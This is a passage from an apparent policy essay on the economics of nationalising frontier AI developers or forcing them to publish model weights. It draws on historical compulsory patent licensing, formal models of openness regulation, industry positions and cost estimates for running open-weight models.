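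Restricted access also concentrates power among the people who have access. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the public had no access to it. A government that controlled every frontier model could keep the best capabilities for its own agencies and friendly companies, and nobody else would have the tools to challenge them. Private control has the same problem on a smaller scale, but several developers compete and a government can regulate them.

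Dividing the authority would reduce the risk. One body could hold the weights, another could approve users, and courts could hear appeals. Congress could require regular reports and let the powers expire unless it renewed them. The bipartisan commission in the senator's bill follows this approach, though its independence would depend partly on whether the president could dismiss its members. The administration has so far kept even its voluntary framework for frontier models secret, which is not encouraging.

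### Staff who leave

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, argues that an AI developer is much more fragile than a steelworks, which would probably go on making steel after a government seized it. jhallard imagines the Pentagon forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to help with certain military work. The company complies, but slowly. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the reorganisations that follow delay other projects. Investors become nervous, so the company cannot pay for the chips it has ordered. The government steps in with loan guarantees, board seats and security clearances, which slow the work further, and it ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

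This story is invented, but parts of it are plausible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Researchers in California can easily join a competitor because the state does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Many are rich enough to quit on principle. jhallard also notes that Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still did not catch up with the leaders. The Chinese government has far more power over its companies, yet the Cairo Review predicts that it will steer them rather than seize them, partly for fear of driving away the best engineers.

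The proposals differ greatly in how likely they are to make employees leave. A 5% public stake would hardly affect most employees. The 50% tax would take about half the value of their shares as well as the founders'. The plan for national laboratories would affect them most, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Nathan Sanders and Schneier accept that some would leave, and expect private competitors to have less money for high salaries if the market collapses. That might be true in the United States, but foreign laboratories could still hire those who leave.

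A publicly owned AI laboratory could avoid the pay scale by hiring a contractor to run it and set salaries, as the nuclear programme did. The Atomic Energy Commission owned its laboratories and plants but hired universities and companies to run them. The University of California, for example, managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Contracting out would not retain staff who object to working for the military or for a particular president.

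Staff departures matter much less if the government only wants to keep an existing model secure and let approved people use it. It would need engineers to run the model and repair its safeguards, but not the small group of researchers who know how to train a better one. Taking over a whole company risks losing those researchers, whereas the government can secure a model and restrict access to it while the developer stays independent and works on its next one.

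## The case for leaving ownership and release to developers

Opponents of all these measures would let each developer decide whether to sell access to a model, publish its weights, or combine the two. They argue first that investors risk their money on frontier models because a successful developer has its model to itself for a time. Past compulsory licences offer some evidence of how much less investors would spend if the government took over or published the best models.

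The developer's exclusive position is also short-lived, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar models, and open-weight models follow within months. In the earlier example, the developer's price of $60 a year causes a deadweight loss of $20 million. If an equally good free model arrives after six months, the loss falls to $10 million without government action.

These two points conflict, however. In the same example, the developer would earn only $50 million before the free model arrived, so it would not have spent $80 million on training. Exclusive returns can pay for frontier models only if rivals are slow, or if the market is so large that a lead of a few months covers the cost. Investors in the leading developers are evidently betting on a very large market.

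In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which models and products will work, and that competing companies find out by trying them. If the government owned the developers, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strongest against a single national laboratory and weaker against a buyout of a finished model, which leaves the developer free to decide what to build next.

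### Why a company would publish a costly model

Some developers earn money by selling what people need to run a model. Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models but charges companies that run them on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). Nvidia benefits when a published model leads more companies to buy its chips.

When a developer publishes a model, outsiders also improve it for free. They find faults, adapt the model to new tasks and often publish the results, which the developer can use when training the next version. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People who have learned to use one family of models are also more likely to choose the next model in that family.

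A company may also publish a model to hurt a rival. If Meta gives away a model that costs $10 a year to run, a competitor can no longer charge $60 for an equally good one. Meta loses little because it has advertising income. It said in 2024 that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic sell access, so they have much less reason to publish their best models.

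### Estimating what openness is worth

Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, tried to measure these motives using monthly data on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They used Hugging Face's records to count how many outside developers built on each model. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six marks, which covered its weights, licence, data and design, and how freely people could retrain it and run it.

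They first estimated that being more open attracted outside developers to weaker models, but that the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative above a quality score of about 0.43. The median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. They also found that a hundred more outside developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality score, although a company's talent might explain both.

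Jamison and Yu then assumed that each company chooses the openness that earns it the most over time. If so, the cost of being slightly more open must equal the immediate benefit plus the benefit expected later. The immediate benefit was less than half the cost, so they attributed the rest of the benefit to better future models and more users. Of the four main companies, only Alibaba had a statistically clear immediate gain, which fits its cloud business.

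This is weaker evidence about publishing weights than it seems, because all 95 models had public weights and received full marks for them. The differences in openness came from things like licences and training data. The later benefit is also an inference. If a company published to hurt a rival, the method would still treat that reason as an expected future gain. The figures are fragile too, because the calculation starts by assuming an immediate benefit of 2.5 per outside developer but ends with an estimate of 0.03, and repeating it to reconcile the two did not give a stable answer.

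### When a rule rewards openness

Governments can encourage publication without ordering it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule of this kind. In the model, a developer whose AI model is less open than a set threshold pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the extra duties.

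In their model, a developer has already built a general-purpose AI model and chooses its openness, *w*. A value near 0 means closed, and 1 means that everything is public. A second company, the specialist, then decides how much to improve the model for a particular use. The two companies agree beforehand how to divide the revenue, which equals the model's final performance, *b*. Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper but leaves the developer with less to charge for. Before any penalty, the developer's payoff is:

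(*s*(1 − *w*) + *rw*)*b* − *aw* − *cb*(1 − *w*)

Here *s* is the developer's share of the revenue from paid access, *r* is the gain in reputation from being open, *a* is the original performance and *c* is the running cost. The term *aw* is what the developer spends on documentation and safety work to open the model.

Suppose that *a* is 1, *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, as in one of the paper's examples, and that the companies split the revenue from paid access equally. A closed model earns the developer 0.49. Opening it to 0.2 would lead the specialist to improve it by 6%, but the developer would earn only 0.24. A penalty below about 0.25 would therefore reduce the developer's earnings without making the model more open, while a larger one would make the developer comply. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, the developer would lose money by complying, so a penalty above 0.49 would drive it out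 of the market. That would leave the specialist without a model, so the rule would reduce openness. In the full analysis, the companies renegotiate the split in response to the rule, which lets the developer stay in the market at somewhat higher thresholds.

Rules work better on weak models. When the original model's performance is only 0.1, the developer and the specialist each earn about 0.05 without a rule. Some combinations of threshold and penalty leave both better off, because the specialist's improvements can more than double the model's performance and the new split favours the developer. Qiu and colleagues find that for high-performing models, a rule can at best shift income from the developer to the specialist.

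The prediction that developers will withdraw depends heavily on the cost of opening a model, and publishing a file costs almost nothing. Without the cost term *aw*, the developer in the example would earn 0.15 from a fully open model and would release it rather than withdraw. But that is less than a third of what the closed model earned, and Qiu and colleagues treat the original training as already paid for, so their results don't show whether the developer would train another model. Their analysis also leaves out safety risks and competition between developers.

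### When full openness raises the price

Xu and colleagues let the developer change its price as well. In the first of their model's two periods, a developer chooses its openness and a high or low fee, and a customer builds an application on its AI model. In the second, a rival offers another AI model at the low fee. The first developer's published material makes the rival's model easier to adopt, but the customer's experience with the first model makes it cheaper to stay. The customer stays if that experience saves it at least as much as the openness would save on the rival's model.

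If experience with the model saves little, the developer opens its model fully, charges the high fee and lets the customer leave. If it saves more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it saves a great deal, the developer charges the low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily, and can then be more open.

A rule requiring full openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer cannot keep the customer. A developer that had been charging the low fee then has no reason to continue and switches to the high one, so the customer may build less in the first period. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss outweighs the gain from making the rival's model easier to adopt.

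The trap arises only in a narrow range under the paper's illustrative numbers. The table below applies the paper's formulas to those numbers. "Strength of learning" is how much a given amount of use reduces the cost of adapting the same model later, and the analysis covers values up to 0.267. Total welfare is the companies' profits plus the benefit to users.

| Strength of learning | Developer's choice without a rule | Effect of the rule on total welfare |
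|---|---|---|
| Below 0.192 | Full openness, high fee | None |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | Restricted openness, high fee | More than doubles |
| 0.237 to 0.257 | Partial openness, low fee | Rises by up to 18% |
| 0.257 to 0.267 | Partial openness, low fee | Falls by up to 9% |

The trap also depends on the developer still controlling the price after opening the model. If the weights are public and the licence allows it, other hosts can undercut the developer. The Manhattan Institute observes that this competition pushes the price of Chinese open-weight models towards the cost of computing. The trap is therefore a better argument against forcing a hosted service to publish its documentation and tools than against forcing a developer to publish weights. It can also disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

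In the same framework, a subsidy for using AI can make models less open. In one example, the government pays 0.5 per unit of use. For a narrow range of learning strengths, around 0.18 to 0.19, the developer responds by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and restricting openness. The customer pays 2 after the subsidy, more than twice the earlier price.

### The industry's programme

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August,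 according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also want it to protect ordinary distillation, which many developers use to improve their models, and to act against unlawful copying of closed models. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after publishing them, and they do not ask the government to make anyone publish.

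Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks charge for running open models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that they still depend on closed models. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter did not commit it to publishing anything.

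Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposes a ban. In a company statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He would require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Developers would still choose whether to publish, but a failed test could presumably stop them.

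Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, because they would slow some of its cheapest competitors. David Sacks and other critics warn that closed developers could use safety rules to keep rivals out. Amodei replies that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, and that this has never been his aim. Nvidia, by contrast, has a commercial interest in both open and closed models, because it can sell chips to the developers of both. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

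The leading laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. An October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would require any laboratory that claimed this protection to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

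A laboratory would accept this trade only if the protection were worth more than the lost sales. The developer in Qiu and colleagues' analysis makes a similar comparison between a penalty and the cost of openness. The companies with the best models have the most to lose, so they might refuse, or publish versions too weak to compete with their own services. The government would also have to prevent rivals allowed to cooperate on security from cooperating on prices.

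### Meta's change of course

Critics of voluntary release object that developers can stop whenever it is no longer profitable. Meta, for example, began publishing its Llama models in February 2023 and became the leading American supplier of open weights. In July 2025, Bellan reported in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* that the company was reconsidering open release. On 8 April 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, and promised open ones later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* describes the concern among developers who had built projects on the older models.

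Those developers kept their copies of Llama but could no longer expect a better free version, and a business that had planned on one had no claim against Meta.

Defenders of voluntary choice can reply that competition soon brought Meta back to open models. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and urged Washington to remove obstacles facing American open models. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta also hoped to stand out from companies that keep their best models closed.

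On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. The licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. This release came only six months after Meta's closed launch, and Chinese companies kept publishing models in the meantime, although no law required any of them to do so.

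But if Nolan is right about Meta's motives, the company returned to open weights partly because it was behind, and it would have less reason to release them if it caught up. Among the models Jamison and Yu studied, openness declined as quality approached the frontier, which fits this pattern. Voluntary release can give the public a steady supply of good models from companies trying to catch up, while the leaders keep the best ones closed. A contract like the one the Manhattan Institute proposes could make the supply more dependable, but a company that takes the lead will want a high price for signing it.

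## Would compulsion or buyouts slow the next generation of models?

If the law forced developers to release frontier weights, other people could build on them, but developers who expected to have to release their next model too might spend less on training it. Economists have good evidence on the first effect, from cases where governments forced patent owners to license their inventions. They have much less evidence on the second, which matters more for whether the next generation of models would be delayed.

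### What users of released inventions did

The US Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917 and amended it a week before the 1918 Armistice to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation, acting for the government, sold American companies non-exclusive licences on German chemical patents at below-market rates.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) tested whether Americans then invented more in the same fields. It sorted 128,953 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one of the 727 licensed patents. It compared the change in American inventors' patenting in those subclasses with the change in the others, where companies had the same tariff protection and access to the same better-trained chemists. The licences raised American patenting by 20% to 25%. French inventors,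 who could not get licences, showed no such increase.

The full effect took years to appear. American companies took out most of their licences between 1919 and 1922, but the largest gains came in patents granted from 1931. Licensed companies still had to learn how to make the products. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but it could not work out how to make its 63 drugs because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

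Model weights can be used without this kind of know-how, so inventions that use them could follow much sooner. But recipients would get no practice in training models, and learning by making things seems to have mattered a great deal in the chemical industry. Du Pont's own licences had about four times as much effect on its patenting as licences held by other companies.

The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network and whose research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor, gave up more patents. In January 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured follow-on innovation by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others of the same age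 and technology class that had attracted equal numbers of citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not cite them more, so a general boom in Bell's fields is an unlikely explanation.

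Young, small companies and individual inventors produced about 70% of the increase. None of it was in telephone equipment. Bell's telephone companies bought from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so other manufacturers could not reach customers and had little use for the free technology. A start-up with free frontier weights would have an easier time because it could rent chips from several cloud companies, but some of those companies also own large stakes in the leading developers.

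Gains of this size are not guaranteed. Watzinger and colleagues compare their result with a study in which citations rose by 50% after courts struck down patents, and with another that found gene patents had no effect on later research.

### What the owners did

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, studied the Germans whose American patents had been confiscated. They divided 79,591 German chemical patents with application dates from 1900 to 1930 into 212 fields. In the 101 fields where American companies had licensed at least one German-owned patent, German inventors' patents rose from an average of 10.8 per field a year before the end of the war to 16.5 afterwards. In the other 111 fields, they rose only from 5.1 to 5.5.

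After allowing for other influences, such as changes in demand, Baten and colleagues associate the licences with a 28% increase in German patenting. Some of the extra patents were probably minor ones that companies filed for tactical reasons. Among patents that owners paid to renew for at least five years, the increase was 17%.

Baten and colleagues think the German companies invested more in research to stay ahead of new competitors. The gains seem to have come mainly from fields where a few companies had held most of the patents, although the estimates for separate groups of fields are imprecise. A monopolist has good reason to work harder when a rival appears. Frontier AI developers are few, but they already compete intensely, so the threat of more rivals might reduce their profits without making them try harder.

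The German companies also lost less than an AI developer would, because the American law did not affect their patents in Germany, where they could still keep competitors out. Publishing a model's weights would end its developer's exclusive position in every country at once.

Bell's new patents, by contrast, cited its own earlier ones less often, by 0.006 citations per patent a year. Watzinger and colleagues point out that this is much smaller than the gain of 0.020 from other companies. But Bell had rarely cited itself to begin with, so their figures imply that its follow-on work on these patents fell by about a third. Its total patenting was only slightly below the level they would have expected from growth in its fields.

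Bell had unusual reasons to keep investing. Regulators let it charge enough for telephone service to earn a set return on its investment, so it could recover much of the cost of research from callers. The decree also let it charge reasonable royalties on later patents, and it set them close to its old rates. Shares in AT&T, Bell's parent company, gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, as a settlement began to look likely. The gain may have reflected relief that the company would avoid the breakup the government had sought, rather than a belief that free licensing was harmless.

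Bell also appears to have delayed its pending patent applications to limit what it gave away, since the free licences covered only patents issued before the decree. The applications began to take longer than comparable ones in the first half of 1955, when Bell probably knew the terms. An AI developer facing a publication law could similarly keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one.

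The evidence on drug companies is thinner. Colleen Chien's *Cheap Drugs at What Price to Innovation* (2003) examined six compulsory licences on drug patents and found no consistent fall in the owners' inventive activity. In *Compulsory Licensing*, the economist David Friedman describes a talk about a six-case study in which only one case showed a visible decline in later patent applications. He objects that the sample was tiny and the data too noisy to support a conclusion either way. Most of the licences in that study were conditions of mergers, so the companies could have abandoned the mergers if the licence terms were too unfavourable.

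A later review, *Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals in High-Income Countries*, found 45 episodes, 24 of them in the United States. Only three clearly led to a price discount. The review found no evidence that countries outside the United States often threaten compulsory licences to get discounts on the newest and most expensive drugs. Drug companies have therefore had little reason to plan their research around losing their next important product.

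### A single release and a standing rule

Once a developer has trained a model, the training money is spent whether or not the model is published. A government that considers only existing models will therefore tend to favour publication, and developers can anticipate that it will have the same reason to publish the next one. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977, using patents as an example.

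Baten and colleagues say that people at the time saw the American seizure as a one-off response to German aggression. They warn that companies may invest less if they expect compulsory licensing to be repeated. They conclude that compulsory licensing can promote innovation if governments credibly reserve it for emergencies, which a rule covering every frontier model would not do.

Canada came closer to having a standing rule. From 1969 until the early 1990s, it routinely let generic drug makers copy patented medicines, usually for a royalty of 4%. But Canada accounted for only about 2% of world drug sales, so even a company that expected to lose its exclusivity there had little reason to cut its research. A law requiring a developer to release its weights to the whole world would put much more of its income at risk.

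### What a model costs and how long it sells

Ben Cottier and colleagues, mostly at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models. An unsigned *Private Company Research Note* puts Anthropic's training costs in 2025 at $4.1 billion, a figure it attributes to leaked documents.

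Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra. That left about 42 cents of each dollar of revenue for staff and everything else. The ratio had been 2.08 in the second quarter, and Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

These figures don't show the profit on serving customers, because the computing bill also covers other work. Before the accounts became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter. That may be too low, because the whole computing and infrastructure bill was only 48% of revenue that quarter, though direct costs can include other things, such as customer support.

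Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its net loss of $104 billion came mostly from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35 billion over the 12 months to September, so the company was close to breaking even on operations while its models were closed. If publishing the weights cut that revenue by a fifth, Anthropic would have to reduce costs, raise more money or spend less on the next model.

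Some of Anthropic's commitments last much longer than a model does. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus to report that Anthropic and SpaceX have a computing contract worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, although it can end early. Anthropic will need several generations of successful models to pay for that much capacity.

It is reasonable to assume that a frontier model earns serious money for about a year, though a popular model may last longer. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers that July. GPT-4 stayed in ChatGPT for about two years, but OpenAI introduced cheaper and better models long before retiring it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

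### How early is too early?

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and sells for 12 months. After running costs, it earns $0.8 billion a month while only the developer has the weights and $0.2 billion a month once they are published. The size of this drop is a guess, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones.

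If publication comes after *m* months, the developer's total earnings in billions of dollars are:

0.8*m* + 0.2(12 − *m*) = 2.4 + 0.6*m*

This reaches $5 billion when *m* is about 4.3. If publication comes any earlier, the developer loses money.

| Publication | Developer's earnings | Profit or loss | Payment that would cover the loss | Payment that would replace all lost earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
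| At launch | $2.4 billion | −$2.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| After 3 months | $4.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| After 4.3 months | $5 billion | $0 | $0 | $4.6 billion |
| After 6 months | $6 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $3.6 billion |
| Never | $9.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $0 | $0 |

Compensation lets a developer publish its weights earlier and still break even. With a payment of $1 billion, it breaks even if it publishes about 2.7 months after launch, and with $2.6 billion it can publish at launch. But a developer that only recovers its costs has no profit to attract investors. To leave it as well off as it would be without publication, the government would have to pay $7.2 billion for publication at launch. A buyout with Kremer's markup would pay even more and could speed up the next model.

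Successful models also have to cover the losses on failed projects. Suppose only 60% of these $5 billion projects produce a model that sells, and the others earn nothing. Each successful model must then earn $8.3 billion for the average project to break even, so publication has to wait 9.9 months. If the government made sure that each successful developer recovered its $5 billion and no more, investors would lose an average of $2 billion per project.

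Competition from other open-weight models reduces the cost of compulsory publication to the developer. If an equally good open-weight model will appear after six months anyway, the developer's income will fall to $0.2 billion a month then, whether or not it has to publish its own model. If open-weight models generally trail by about six months, as they seem to in hacking, a rule requiring publication after six months might hardly affect investment, but it would also give the public little.

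The example also shows how much developers' expectations matter. Suppose that, after a one-off release, a developer sees a 10% chance that the government will publish its next model at launch without payment. Its expected earnings fall by $0.72 billion, to $8.88 billion, and the model is still well worth training. If publication is certain, expected earnings fall by $7.2 billion. The developer breaks even when the chance is about 64%, ignoring the extra return that investors want for taking risks.

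A developer that cannot recover $5 billion may still train a cheaper model. If it had to publish the weights after three months, it could recover a budget of $4.2 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grow 2.4 times a year, and on that trend the smaller budget would set spending back by between two and three months. If the developer had to publish at launch, the budget would fall to $2.4 billion, setting spending back by about ten months. The model itself might be delayed by less, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. But a rule that applied to every generation might slow the growth in spending as well as cutting its level once.

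### What financial markets can show

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points from 15 trading days before the median closed release to 15 trading days after it, and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release.

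The rise in long-term interest rates around open-weight releases has several possible explanations. In theory, rates rise when people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save, so the rise might mean that investors expected more growth from open models than from closed ones. But rates should also rise if people think a catastrophe is more likely, since savings would be useless afterwards. Björkegren adds that companies may borrow more to invest in their own computers when they can run open models.

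Another difficulty is that the 47 windows overlap, so an average trading day in the period fell in about two of them. Björkegren's main method allows for this, but it assumes that the effects of different releases can be added together. Other news may also have moved the bond market around the release dates.

Share prices would be a better guide to developers' incentives. Björkegren finds hints that American technology companies closely associated with AI had lower returns around open-weight releases, but the results are too noisy to give much confidence. The releases were also all voluntary, so they gave investors no reason to think that a government would publish the next closed model.

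Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. Investors apparently feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Eight days later Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans for about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and later raised the figure. Google kept investing despite a free competitor, but it could still keep its own best models closed, which a publication law would prevent.

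### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figures are the monthly earnings and full development costs of individual models, including failed ones. Companies publish only totals, which don't show how quickly a model's income falls when a similar open-weight model appears. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence before proposing a date for publishing the weights.

Economists would also need to see how developers reacted to a rule they expected to last. If a law covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, researchers could check whether developers started building models just below the limit. They could also compare the budgets of companies the law covered with those of companies it didn't, but there are so few frontier developers that one company's change of strategy could distort the result.

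Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so researchers could study how the price moved when a publication bill unexpectedly advanced or failed. The price changes would show how much profit investors expected the company to lose, but not how much less it would spend on research. Kremer's auction would sell some randomly chosen models instead of publishing them, so researchers could compare what people built on the published models and on the sold ones. With only a few frontier models a year, a clear answer might take a decade.

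### Those who would welcome a slowdown

Some people would count slower investment as a benefit. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Supporters of such a ban can argue that developers already spend too much, because each is racing the others and would not suffer all the harm from a disaster. On this view, a ten-month setback would give safety researchers and governments time to catch up.

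The case for slowing AI development is a serious reply to the claim that any loss of investment is bad, but compulsory publication would be a strange way to slow it. It would reduce the leader's reward while giving every competitor, including the least careful, a copy of the leader's model. Compulsory licensing of German patents helped American companies catch up, and the German companies responded by patenting more. A tax on very large training runs, or a legal limit on their size, could slow the leaders without giving their weights to anyone. People who want a slower pace have even less reason to support a generous buyout, because it would make the next model more profitable to train.

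## How much would the public gain from having the weights?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gives a fair idea of what people could do with a published frontier model. When it came out in July 2026, it ranked third on a broad index of model ability, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Few people can afford to run K3, even though anyone can download it.

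### Running a frontier-size model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a compressed format. The cloud company DigitalOcean relays a recommendation to use at least one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or similar, and several such machines for a busy service. Featherless, which sells hosting and so has an interest in making ownership look expensive, puts the hardware at $740,000. Renting eight B300s for a year would cost about as much, roughly $760,000, based on the late-November price of $10.85 per chip per hour reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

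A large company or hospital group could pay that. Nearly everyone else would buy access from a hosting firm. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 90 companies selling access to models in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Competition among hosts should push their prices down towards the cost of the chips.

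For K3, that cost is an estimated 50 cents of chip rent per million tokens at the November price. The estimate is based on SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3*, which reports that one B300 handled 6,083 tokens a second, or 21.9 million an hour, in a test with software agents writing code. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives only 10 cents because it uses the largest cloud companies' chip prices, which work out at about $2.20 an hour.

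To compare these costs with what customers pay, suppose that 80% of an agent's tokens are input it has already sent, 15% are new input and 5% are output. Repeated input sells at a tenth of the normal input price. Taboga lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and K3 at $3 and $15.

| One million tokens of agent work | Price or cost |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 at Anthropic's prices | $4.80 |
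| K3 at Moonshot's prices | $1.44 |
| Chip rent for K3 at $10.85 an hour, with the chips busy half the time | $0.99 |
| Chip rent for K3 at $2.20 an hour, with the chips busy half the time | $0.20 |

If Fable 5 cost as much to run as K3, publishing it might cut the price from $4.80 to somewhat more than $0.99, since hosts also have to pay staff. About $0.79 of the remaining price would come from the high rent on chips. Some of that pays for the flexibility of renting by the hour, but most of it probably reflects a shortage of chips. An eight-chip machine bought for $740,000 and run for four years would cost $2.64 per chip-hour before electricity, a quarter of the November rent. These figures are rough, because Anthropic keeps the size of Fable 5 secret and the mix of tokens in SemiAnalysis's test may differ from the mix used here.

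Publishing weights doesn't produce any chips. Customers who left Anthropic for a cheaper host would free some of Anthropic's chips, but new users would need additional ones and would bid up chip rents until enough had been built. If scarcity raised the cost of serving a customer in the earlier example from $10 a year to more than $30, the third million people would still go without. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it didn't have the computing capacity to serve them.

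Comparing prices per token can also be misleading, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. K3 used about 130 million output tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Taboga calculates that the whole set cost 57% less with K3 than with Fable 5 and 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though K3 took longer to answer than either. People whose work K3 can do already have access to that saving, so publishing Fable 5 would help those who need a better model.

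### Users who pay more than they seem to need to

Many customers pass up the savings that open models already offer. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, yet they processed 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the revenue. Their advantage on standard tests was only about 10%, and open models typically caught up in three to six months.

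Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had chosen a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on the tests. Moving all of them to the open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimate that the whole market for this kind of access was worth $35.1 billion in 2025, and the same percentage cut across that market would save $24.8 billion. Their other methods give figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

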